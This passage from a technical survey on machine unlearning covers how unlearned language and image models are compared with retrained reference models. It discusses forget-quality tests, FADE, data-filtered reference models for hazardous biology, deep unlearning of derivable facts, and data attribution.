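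The benchmark then compares the two models' ratios over the whole forget set with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible cut-off, the test calculates the share of each model's ratios below it. G is the largest difference between the two models' shares. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the p-value for n questions as approximately 2·exp(−n·G²). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as G if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls it "forget quality", and higher is better.

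In the following invented example, 20% of the retrained model's ratios are below 0.5, and the largest difference is always at that cut-off. Forty questions cover two authors, or 1% of TOFU.

| Model compared with the retrained one | Questions | Ratios below 0.5 | Difference G | Approximate p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 40 | 75% | 0.55 | 0.00001 |
| Unlearned | 40 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
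| Unlearned, larger forget set | 400 | 45% | 0.25 | 0.00000000003 |
| Unlearned too far | 400 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.0000002 |

The unlearned model passes at the usual 0.05 level with 40 questions but fails badly with 400, although the difference is the same size. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference, not that the models are equivalent. The last model fails in the other direction, because it now rates the right answers as less plausible than a model never trained on them would.

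To check the test, *TOFU* (2024) compared pairs of models that had not seen the forget data. The p-values ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99, so on this evidence the test does not produce false positives for models that lack the data.

Forget quality can miss knowledge that a model still has, though. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Forget quality, reported as a base-10 logarithm, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where zero is best. The model still repeated original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When Cho and colleagues replaced the paraphrased answers in the test with the original ones, the score fell to −31.05. A score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the unlearned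 and retrained models still differed by TOFU's test. But anyone using the score to rank methods would have seen a big improvement.

### Scores with and without a reference

*MUSE* (2024), a benchmark that uses news articles and books, describes an ideal in which an unlearned model scores about the same as a retrained one on any measure. Only some of its scores build in that comparison. One that does is privacy leakage, which uses a membership inference attack to separate forget-set texts from similar texts that were never in the training data. The attack's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random text from the first group above one from the second, so 0.5 is chance. As *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula,

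PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

If the retrained model gives 0.5 and the unlearned model gives 0.7, the result is +0.4. If the unlearned model gives 0.3, the result is −0.4, which is just as bad because an attacker who notices that the ranking is usually backwards can reverse it and be right 70% of the time.

MUSE also measures whether a model reproduces the forget set's text and whether it can answer questions about that text. Both scores measure the overlap between the model's output and the correct text. Researchers often interpret them without comparing them to a retrained model's scores. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), for example, treats less verbatim overlap as stronger protection. This makes sense for an output claim, but a score of zero can be too low for an influence claim, because a retrained model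 will produce some of the same words by chance or from what it knows about the subject.

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE that avoids fixed answers altogether. They sample 100 answers per question from each model and calculate how much less probable each model finds the other's answers than its own:

FADE = E[log(p_r(x) / p_u(x))] for answers x from the retrained model + E[log(p_u(x) / p_r(x))] for answers x from the unlearned model

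Here p_r and p_u are the probabilities under the retrained and unlearned models. FADE is zero for identical models. Even two retrained models differ, so Cho and colleagues also computed FADE between models retrained with three different seeds and used the result as a realistic target.

None of the five unlearning methods tested on TOFU came close to that target. Two levelled off far from it, and two others, including gradient ascent, moved further away as unlearning went on. The fifth had nearly ideal forget quality and kept most of the model's usefulness when it removed 10% of the authors, but its distance from the target, as measured by FADE, was still large.

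When asked about the profession of one fictitious author's father, the three retrained models guessed. They gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%, all far higher than the probability from any unlearned model. Several unlearned models kept repeating the same word, and another often replied that it did not know. A model that has never read about the author would rarely do either, because it was fine-tuned to answer such questions confidently.

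The results for image generators were similar. Cho and colleagues removed the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh, one at a time, from versions of Stable Diffusion. For Van Gogh, FADE was 1.92 between retrained models and 108.2 between the original model and a retrained one. Between the unlearned models and a retrained one, it ranged from 149.2 to 327.8, depending on the unlearning method. The original model was closer to the retrained model than any unlearned model was, even though it could still imitate Van Gogh. With two of the methods, a style classifier failed to recognise Van Gogh at least 98% of the time, but this was because the images had almost no style. The retrained models consistently produced images in a wrong style.

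Cho and colleagues conclude that these methods do not achieve the main goal of unlearning. That is right if the goal is to match a retrained model, but a high FADE score is not evidence that a model retains the forgotten material. A model that has collapsed into repeating one word scores very badly, yet it may be unable to convey any information. The image experiment also has an imperfect reference, because the retrained models lacked all three painters while each unlearned model had to lose only one. A model that retained Monet's style might reasonably use it when prompted for a Van Gogh.

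### Testing the tests

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested 12 common measures on models whose training data they knew. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on material that included the TOFU facts to be forgotten, sometimes reworded or presented as biographies, and 30 on similar material without those facts. A good measure should score the two groups differently. They define a measure's faithfulness as the probability that it ranks a random model from the first group above one from the second.

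The truth ratio did best, at 0.95. Word overlap with the correct answer scored only 0.79, partly because a model can match an answer's wording without knowing the fact. Membership inference attacks reached up to 0.93, but their results were unstable when Dorna and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, which adds no knowledge. The truth ratio was also poor at predicting which models would relearn the facts unusually fast, so a model's answers can match well even when the knowledge is easy to restore. Across all the tests, the best measure was extraction strength, which is based on how easily a model reproduces the training text.

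Dorna and colleagues then compared eight unlearning methods. Some of their results show the effect of rewarding forgetting without limit. A higher forgetting score means less remaining knowledge, and the combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any part is low.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
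| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, had a forgetting score about three times the retrained model's. Its privacy score was close to zero because it behaved so differently from the retrained model on the forget set. SimNPO, which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, almost exactly matched the retrained model's forgetting score and ranked first overall.

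The retrained model scores only 0.58 out of 1, even though it is supposed to be the ideal. Another model could score higher by forgetting more, as long as its privacy score did not fall too far. A developer making an influence claim should therefore report how far its model's score is from the retrained model's, in either direction, rather than rank methods by how much they forget.

Scoring below the retrained reference model is a failure for two reasons. First, it can reveal what the developer removed. Cho and colleagues point out that if an image generator loses all style only when asked for Van Gogh, users can tell that somebody removed his style. Similarly, an oddly bad answer about one person could reveal that this person had asked for their data to be deleted. Second, pushing the score below the retrained model's may also destroy knowledge that the retain set supports.

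In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) try to avoid both problems by training an image classifier to treat the photographs to be forgotten like photographs it has never seen, rather than to get them wrong. As the target, they use the original model's average predictions on separate photographs from the same classes. This is more realistic than a random label, because a model that has never seen a particular cat photograph usually still recognises a cat. The resulting models closely matched retrained ones under membership inference attacks. However, the method requires suitable unseen data and gives no formal guarantee.

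### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that a developer could not prove deletion even by showing that training without the listed documents can produce exactly the weights of its unlearned model, because different datasets can lead to the same model.

Their argument relies on how training uses batches. Each example has a gradient (the direction and size of the change in the weights that would alter its error fastest), and training changes the weights according to the average gradient of the batch. For example, if a model has a single weight and a batch contains two photographs with gradients 2 and 4, the average is 3. Two other photographs with gradients 1 and 5 have the same average, so training on them would move the weight to the same place.

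A company could satisfy a deletion request without changing its model. In its training log, it would replace every batch that contained the person's photograph with one that doesn't but has the same effect on the model, then present the new log as a record of training without the photograph. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Exact matches are hard to find when a model has many weights, so they search through random batches for the closest one. The difference only has to be as small as the numerical differences that appear when someone repeats a training step on different hardware. Their experiments show that this is possible with standard models and datasets.

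Thudi and colleagues conclude that closeness between weights cannot define unlearning, and that a training log cannot prove the absence of a data point. Their argument is less damaging to the distributional definition than to a comparison of two individual models. A company that always keeps the original model produces models from T(D), which can be very different from T(R) even if a particular model could have come from either. But the distributional definition describes a procedure, so nobody can confirm that a company met it by inspecting the one model the company releases.

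Thudi and colleagues argue that the only claim about unlearning outsiders can audit is that the company ran a particular algorithm. They suggest using verifiable computation, which lets outsiders check that a computer performed a given calculation. Garg and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming the company is honest, since a dishonest one could always keep a secret copy of the data.

### When the order of training matters

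An honest developer may also be using a method that cannot reach the retrained model. Many methods for language models use only gradients from the forget set, which saves compute because they don't process the rest of the data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, call such methods local and show that the result can depend on the order in which the model originally learned things, which a local method does not take into account.

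Their theorem is about linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. One copy of the model trains on dataset A and then on B, and another trains on B and then on A. They have seen the same data but end up with slightly different weights. Both then go through identical gradient ascent on the same forget set. After enough steps, the average squared difference between their predictions on a test set is at least

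C · (1 + ρ)^(2t)

where t is the number of steps and C and ρ are positive constants. C depends on how much the copies differed at the start in the directions that the forget set affects, and ρ depends on the forget set and the step size. The difference therefore grows exponentially.

The difference between the two copies' weights grows because gradient ascent changes a prediction more when it is further from the forgotten answer. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's cancels out the answer, and each step multiplies the remaining difference by more than one. With a single weight, a forget example whose input is 1, and a step size of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.1, so a difference of 0.01 becomes about 1.2 after 50 steps.

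Two models that are both close to the same retrained model must also be close to each other. Once they have diverged enough, at most one of them can match the retrained model. A method that ignores training history therefore cannot guarantee a match for every model it is applied to.

Arguably, the two copies should not share a target. If the order of training is part of the procedure, then retraining in each order gives its own document-removed model. This weakens the result for short runs, but gradient ascent still fails in the long run. The distance between the two targets is fixed while the distance between the copies keeps growing, so eventually at least one copy must be far from its own target. But developers usually stop after a few steps to avoid ruining the model, and the theorem alone does not show that the problem is serious by then.

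Yu and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen language models with between about 1 billion and 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: following instructions, the TOFU facts, mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in the same order, but the refusals could come first, second, third or last. The researchers then tried to unlearn the refusals with three local methods. (Their aim was to study the effect of training order, and the refusals were just a convenient forget set.)

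This design also answers the objection about separate targets. Without the refusals, all four versions of a model have the same three stages in the same order, so they share one document-removed model. The versions still behaved differently within a few unlearning steps. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, differed by more than 20 percentage points between some versions of the same model. Yu and colleagues did not try to establish which came closest to the document-removed model, but such large differences mean that they could not all have been close.

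In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, unlearning was slowest when the refusals had come last. With gradient ascent on the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the average log probability of the refusals fell by 14.9 when they had come first and by only 2.9 when they had come last. The same number of unlearning steps can therefore be too many for one model and too few for another that has seen the same data in a different order.

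Training order also affected whether unlearning one wording of an answer made other wordings less likely. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model two differently worded unsafe answers and one refusal for each of 40 prompts, in six different orders, and then unlearned one of the unsafe answers. Only the targeted wording became less likely in four of the orders, while both wordings did in the other two. A developer who finds that a method removes paraphrases from one model therefore cannot assume that it will do so in another.

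The theorem covers only gradient ascent in linear regression, and the experiments extend the finding to three local methods. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA, and certified methods that rely on more access or stronger assumptions. The first group includes the common procedure of lowering performance on the forget set while preserving it on the retain set. *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026) shows that a method can use forget-set gradients and still have a formal guarantee, but that method also samples from the retain data.

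According to Yu and colleagues, when a model has been trained in stages, a method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and matching the retrained model. A developer that trained its own model can give up either of the first two if it kept the data and good records. Someone who downloads a model with open weights often has neither the data nor the records, and so has the least basis for claiming that a local method undid the influence of particular documents. They could try to estimate how a retrained model would behave, but that usually requires the training data too.

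## Deciding which related data must also be left out

Before a developer can retrain a model without some data, somebody has to decide which documents to leave out. TOFU makes this easy because the authors it profiles are fictitious. In an ordinary training set, the same content appears in many forms, and "without the data" does not specify which of them to leave out.

Suppose a local newspaper asks a developer to remove an article reporting that the town's mayor resigned on 3 May. The developer could leave out any of the following:

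- the article and exact copies of it on other sites
- near-copies, such as a syndicated version with a new headline
- paraphrases, such as a rival paper's rewrite
- independent sources of the same fact, such as the council's minutes
- premises from which the fact follows, such as one page saying that the deputy took over on 3 May and another saying that a deputy takes over on the day a mayor resigns.

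Each addition to the list of excluded data gives a different retrained model. If the list contains only the exact copies, the model can probably still give the date. If it contains all the related data, the model probably can't, but it also lacks facts about the deputy and the town's rules that nobody asked to remove.

### Text that survives its own deletion

Developers usually decide whether a text is in a training set by checking whether it shares n-grams, or runs of n tokens, with the documents there. On a common definition, the text is a member if it shares at least one n-gram with any document. If n is the length of the whole text, only an exact copy counts, while if n = 5, any five shared tokens in a row are enough.

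In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) retrained models under several versions of this definition. They first trained models of about 350 million to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. For every training document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences. They then deleted those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

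When they deleted only exact 50-token matches, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. When they deleted every passage that shared any five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%. These percentages were fairly stable across model sizes.

Many of the sequences that survived exact deletion were stock text, such as the notice that a family-history website prints for every surname, study-guide citations that differ only in title and date, and a standard definition of dyslexia. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for text similar to some of these sequences, chosen at random, and found near-copies of every one. The sequences that survived the five-token rule were more often patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no sign that a model had produced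 a distinctive text without near-copies in its training data or an obvious pattern to follow.

The 40% is a share of the sequences that the first model could already reproduce, and models tend to memorise text that appears many times. Testing only the opening of each document probably also favours stock text. The figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary documents. After exact deletion, a model would be much less likely to reproduce a distinctive essay that had appeared only once in the data.

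Even so, the two rules produce very different reference models, and a developer could describe either as "retrained without the data". An unlearned model that completes 20% of the sequences has removed too much by the exact-match standard and far too little by the five-token standard.

The stricter rule also removes much more of the training data. Exact deletion left 99.95% of the training tokens in place and the ten-token rule left about 98%, but the five-token rule left only 69%. The loss was this large partly because Liu and colleagues deleted so many sequences at once. Each 50-token sequence contains 46 runs of five tokens, so the list of forbidden runs could have reached seven million, and many of them would have been everyday phrases. Removing one article this way would discard far less data.

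In a second experiment, the researchers taught models to recite texts that were never in the training data by the n-gram definition. They took recent passages, including part of a *New York Times* article, and created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on the garbled versions alone. With about half the tokens in each version replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion weights learned to complete one passage exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, because it changes the tokens without changing the words. Cutting the text into short pieces mostly failed.

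Liu and colleagues conclude that no single n defines membership satisfactorily, and that a better measure of overlap would not be enough because the definition ignores other information that reaches the training algorithm. For example, whoever builds the garbled versions needs the full text to do it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the unit of data could be a group of similar texts. A model's ability to complete a text is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the training set contained the text itself, although they failed to produce the second experiment's effect with natural data. They also caution that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a text, since their retrained models were the ideal that unlearning methods try to match.

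### Facts that the remaining documents support

Someone who objects to an article would usually object to a near-copy of it too. Facts are harder to decide about, because a newspaper that owns an article doesn't own the facts in it, such as the date a mayor resigned. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark on the principle that a model should lose information that only the removed document supports and keep information that other documents also support.

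DUSK consists of five documents about 120 invented professors, with 20 questions and answers for each professor. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers twelve who appear in no other. The documents differ in style, with one written as a set of interviews and another as a series of lists. The forget set is one whole document. Proper unlearning should remove the facts about the twelve professors unique to that document, along with the document's wording, even about the shared professors, but it should preserve the facts about the shared professors.

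Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on all five documents, and a reference model on the other four. They then applied nine unlearning methods to the first model. For four of the methods, the table shows how much the models' answers overlap with the correct ones, scored out of 100. NPO is a more stable variant of gradient ascent. TAU uses gradient ascent and also subtracts the weight changes that fine-tuning on the forget set produces.

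| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Shared facts | Facts only in the retained documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

The retrained model lost nearly all the unique facts and almost none of the shared ones. None of the nine methods came close to this. Gradient ascent removed more unique facts than any other method, but the model still scored 24.3 on them, and its score on shared facts had halved. Most methods stopped the model from reproducing the document's wording, so a test of wording alone would have made them look much better.

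Some of the damage follows from the experiment's design, because Jeung and colleagues stopped each method only after a pass through the data had brought its score on facts found only in the retained documents below 70. This stopping rule doesn't explain why, relative to the retrained model, accuracy almost always fell further on shared facts than on those facts. The reason is probably that the forget set also contains the shared facts, so the methods directly target knowledge that the model should keep.

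Shared facts also change the expected result of a privacy test. A membership inference attack on the retrained model can still partly distinguish the removed document from unseen text, because that model learned about 60 of the document's 72 professors from the other documents. Jeung and colleagues therefore use MUSE's privacy leakage score, which accounts for this.

DUSK's principle suits erasure and copyright requests, but not hazardous knowledge, which a developer wants removed no matter how many documents contain it. Each fact in DUSK appears either in one document or in all five, and Jeung and colleagues know which. Real data are less orderly, and a developer would have to find a fact's other sources before deciding whether the model may keep it.

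The person who writes a deletion request can also omit facts the model has learned or include facts it hasn't. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU, then used gradient ascent to unlearn five of the ten. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 0.995 to 0.312 for the listed facts. For the five unlisted facts, it fell from 0.996 to 0.624, about the same as for facts about unrelated authors, so the unlisted facts were affected only by general damage to the model. When Kim and colleagues added to the list five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability for the original listed facts fell only slightly further, but the probability for unrelated authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658.

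A list that is too short therefore fails in much the same way for unlearning and retraining. A list that is too long affects them differently, because listing a document that was never in the training data has no effect on a retrained model but can harm an unlearned one. Kim and colleagues propose writing the list by repeatedly questioning the model about the person and keeping the details that are consistent across its answers. The resulting list matches the information in the model but doesn't identify the training documents that information came from, so this method suits an information claim better than an influence claim.

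### Facts that follow from other facts

Removing every statement of a fact may leave other facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone who asks for those two facts can deduce the third.

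They define "deep unlearning" to rule this out. K is the set of facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost, and L a set of logical rules, such as the rule that a husband's child is also the wife's. (The rule fits their invented families better than real ones.) The deductive closure Ω(K \ U, L) contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact k if

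k ∉ Ω(K \ U, L)

A set of removals is minimal if it achieves this but no smaller part of it would. In the example, it is enough to remove the target and either the fact about Camila's husband or the fact about Wyatt's father. So there are at least two minimal sets, and there is no logical reason to prefer either. Wu and colleagues searched a dataset with 400 family relationships and 48 rules, and found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts.

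Wu and colleagues score a method by its recall, which is the share of a minimal set that it removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. A method that removes only the target in the example has removed one fact out of two, so its recall is 0.5. A second score, accuracy, is the share of all other facts that the model kept. They tested four unlearning methods on four language models, asking each method to forget one fact at a time. The methods removed the target without much trouble, but they either failed to reach high recall or lost more than 20% of the other facts. They did somewhat better on larger models.

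This is a problem for retraining as well. A list of documents makes the document-removed model well defined, but an instruction to remove a fact and whatever implies it gives one candidate reference model for each minimal set. In the example, one candidate can identify Camila's husband and another can identify Wyatt's father. Both meet the instruction, and an unlearned model that closely matches one will differ from the other.

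Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose among the sets by how confident the model is in each fact. Their method, DUMIC, prompts the model to find chains of facts that connect the subject and object of the target fact. It also looks for names that appear in the model's activations but not in its answers. A language model then checks whether each chain supports the target. Of the sets of facts whose removal would break every chain, DUMIC selects the one with the lowest total confidence.

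The running example is that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. The model can infer this because Arthur is the father of both and Molly is the mother of both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. Either parent is enough to infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings, so DUMIC must remove at least one fact about each parent. It chooses the facts with the lowest total confidence, which are the two about Ginny (0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3), and leaves the two about Ron in place.

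In tests on Qwen and Gemma models with about 30 billion weights, Wang and colleagues found that when only the target was removed, it could still be reliably inferred. DUMIC made the forgetting deeper and did less damage than removing every supporting fact. However, it can break only the chains it finds. Its tie-breaking rule is also a policy choice, because it removes whatever the model had the least confidence in, which may be unrelated to what the requester wanted. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) uses a similar idea for testing. It extracts related facts from the unlearned model and uses a stronger language model to try to infer the target from them.

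In these studies, somebody first gets the premises out of the model and then reasons from them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a language model can do the reasoning itself during training, by inferring censored knowledge from hints scattered across its training documents. Leading models of the time could do this across five tasks. In one task, the model worked out that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer other questions. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on input-output pairs could state the function that connected them.

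No document in such a training set states the conclusion, so a filter that looks for statements of it would find nothing to remove. These tasks show that a model can learn a fact its training data never states, so a developer making a safety claim has to filter by topic. The tasks are much tidier than a web crawl containing scattered hints about a pathogen, however, and they don't show how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

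### Models trained without a topic

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to remove hazardous biology. They first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology papers on subjects related to biological threats. The filter kept the roughly 91.6% of pretraining documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A small classifier then labeled each remaining document as either about the unwanted subject or ordinary biology. Because the classifier processed so few documents, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

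Only some of the models were trained on data filtered with both stages. The stronger filter removes everything that the list of terms flags, without using the classifier. The weaker one does the same for most of pretraining but adds the classifier in the final phase, which contains more instructional and specialist text. Adding the classifier cut the share of documents removed in that phase from 9.36% to 4.96%. Both filters are designed to remove too much rather than too little, so the stronger one also discards papers that the classifier would have passed as harmless.

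The filtered models' results depended on the format of the question. On 1,076 questions that the researchers scored by the probability the model gave each answer on its own, the filtered models did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with Circuit Breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The researchers saw no overall loss on general tests outside biology.

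O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, then mixed the results into the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. If so, a document with no correct information on the topic can still affect a test of it, so anyone designing a topic filter has to consider vocabulary as well as facts.

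The filtered models largely resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens from the papers from which the researchers had drawn the key terms. When the researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Such text teaches almost nothing about hazardous biology, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered weights held little knowledge to bring back.

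The resistance is modest in absolute terms. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, but they expect getting good training data to be the obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information given to them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on the questions with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. A topic-removed model is therefore a reference for what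 is in the weights, but not for what a person can do with the model and a search engine.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a few sentences matter, and it misses short passages in documents on other subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. They therefore filter individual tokens. They try to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology.

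A classifier marks each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides. The researchers then use one of two methods. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model can't read them. This makes the text less coherent but gives the model less to learn from.

The researchers compared token filtering with document filtering at many levels of strictness. For the same damage to the prediction of medical papers, token filtering did less damage to the prediction of biology papers. They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and measured how much less training computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest size, the unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation used for the token-filtered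 model and about 1/30 of that used for the document-filtered model. Both types of filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

Both effects grew with the size of the model. A developer who can't afford a full-sized reference, and instead trains a small filtered model and a small unfiltered one, will probably underestimate the gap between their large counterparts. That could make an unlearning method look more complete than it is, because the developer would expect a model that lost the topic to do only a little worse. The trend may not continue, though. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

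Fine-tuning on medical text could restore the lost performance, but slowly. At 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model as one unlearned with RMU.

The results also depend on the classifier. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate but removes more harmless text. They also point out that the classifier identifies tokens related to medical knowledge, while the aim is to remove tokens that improve medical ability. Some text might improve that ability without mentioning medicine, and finding it would require methods that estimate the influence of particular training data.

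### How far a filter has to reach

Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models using data filters of several widths, so their study directly shows how much the choice of boundary matters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The next also removed proteins from other viruses that infect eukaryotes, the third removed proteins from all viruses, and the widest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

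The widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8% of the data instead of 0.11%), but at 650 million weights it damaged the prediction of viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. When a filter removed some viral families and kept others, the models got worse mainly on the families they had not seen. They apparently didn't learn much about one family from another, so related data mattered less than the work on derivable facts might suggest. Language is probably different, because one text can state or imply what another says. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

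As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had more effect on larger models. One test scored the models' predictions of mutation effects by their rank correlation with laboratory results. From the smallest to the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 when all viral proteins were left out of training. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical.

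In the same test, the apparent effect of filtering depends on the reference. The researchers fine-tuned the largest model from the widest filter on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model, which had not been fine-tuned. When the unfiltered model got the same fine-tuning, it also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead. The first comparison makes the filter look mostly undone. The second is better evidence of how much filtering still lowers the model's performance, because both models had the same fine-tuning.

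### What else the comparison model loses

A comparison with a topic-removed model is only as good as the match between the two models in everything except the topic. Wide filters make this match worse. The protein models come close to a full match, because removing viral proteins barely changed their predictions for other proteins. In text, harmless and hazardous material share pages, sentences and vocabulary. The topic-removed model may therefore score lower than the unlearned model because its training data lacked the hazardous papers, or because the data also lacked much ordinary science.

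Suppose an unlearned model scores 55% on introductory virology, while a topic-removed model scores 65% with a narrow filter and 45% with a wide one (these figures are invented). Compared with the narrow-filter model, unlearning destroyed ten points' worth of harmless knowledge. It did no excess damage compared with the wide-filter model, and may even have left too much knowledge in place. We can't tell from the scores which filter drew the boundary in the right place.

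The existing models do not settle the question for virology either. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the hazardous questions. They also left both out of their general knowledge test. This is reasonable for measuring side effects that everyone would regret, but a wide filter does most of its unintended harm in the subjects closest to the target, which these tests leave out.

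Filtering can also change the training in less obvious ways. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they trained on a little of the remaining text more than once. In the final phase of training with the weaker filter, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that the list of terms had flagged but the classifier had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, which makes the comparison fairer than if the filtered model had trained on less science.

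A developer could also train a model on data that leaves out a similar amount of harmless biology instead. If that model's score on the hazardous questions also falls, some of the topic-removed model's low score comes from losing biology in general. This takes another pretraining run, though smaller models could give a rough idea of the effect.

It would also help if developers trained reference models with two or three filters of different widths, as Maiwald and colleagues did, and published the filtering rules with the results. If the unlearned model matches every reference, the claim of removal hardly depends on the exact boundary. If it matches only one, the claim holds only for that filter's boundary, and the developer should say what material the filter removed.

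## Estimating the missing model by data attribution

Each reference model requires a training run, and a developer may get many removal requests for the same model. Data attribution methods are meant to reduce this computation by estimating how a model's outputs would change if some of its training data had been absent, ideally without a new training run for every question. With good enough estimates, a developer could learn roughly how the document-removed model would score without training it.

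The basic quantity is the leave-one-out effect. For a training example z, a training set D and some measurement of the model, such as the probability that it answers a question correctly,

leave-one-out effect of z = measurement after training on D − measurement after training on D without z

If the probability is 0.90 with a document and 0.85 without it, the document's effect is 0.05. Leaving out a whole forget set at once gives its group effect, which an influence claim about several documents depends on. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes research on group effects as limited, although the combined effect of related examples is often much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

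Some researchers use "attribution" for other tasks. *DataDignity* (2026) tests whether a method can find the invented article that a model's answer came from, and every model tested has trained on all the articles. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, hide the nouns in a question and measure how much the same model's predictions change. Neither task involves predicting a model trained on less data.

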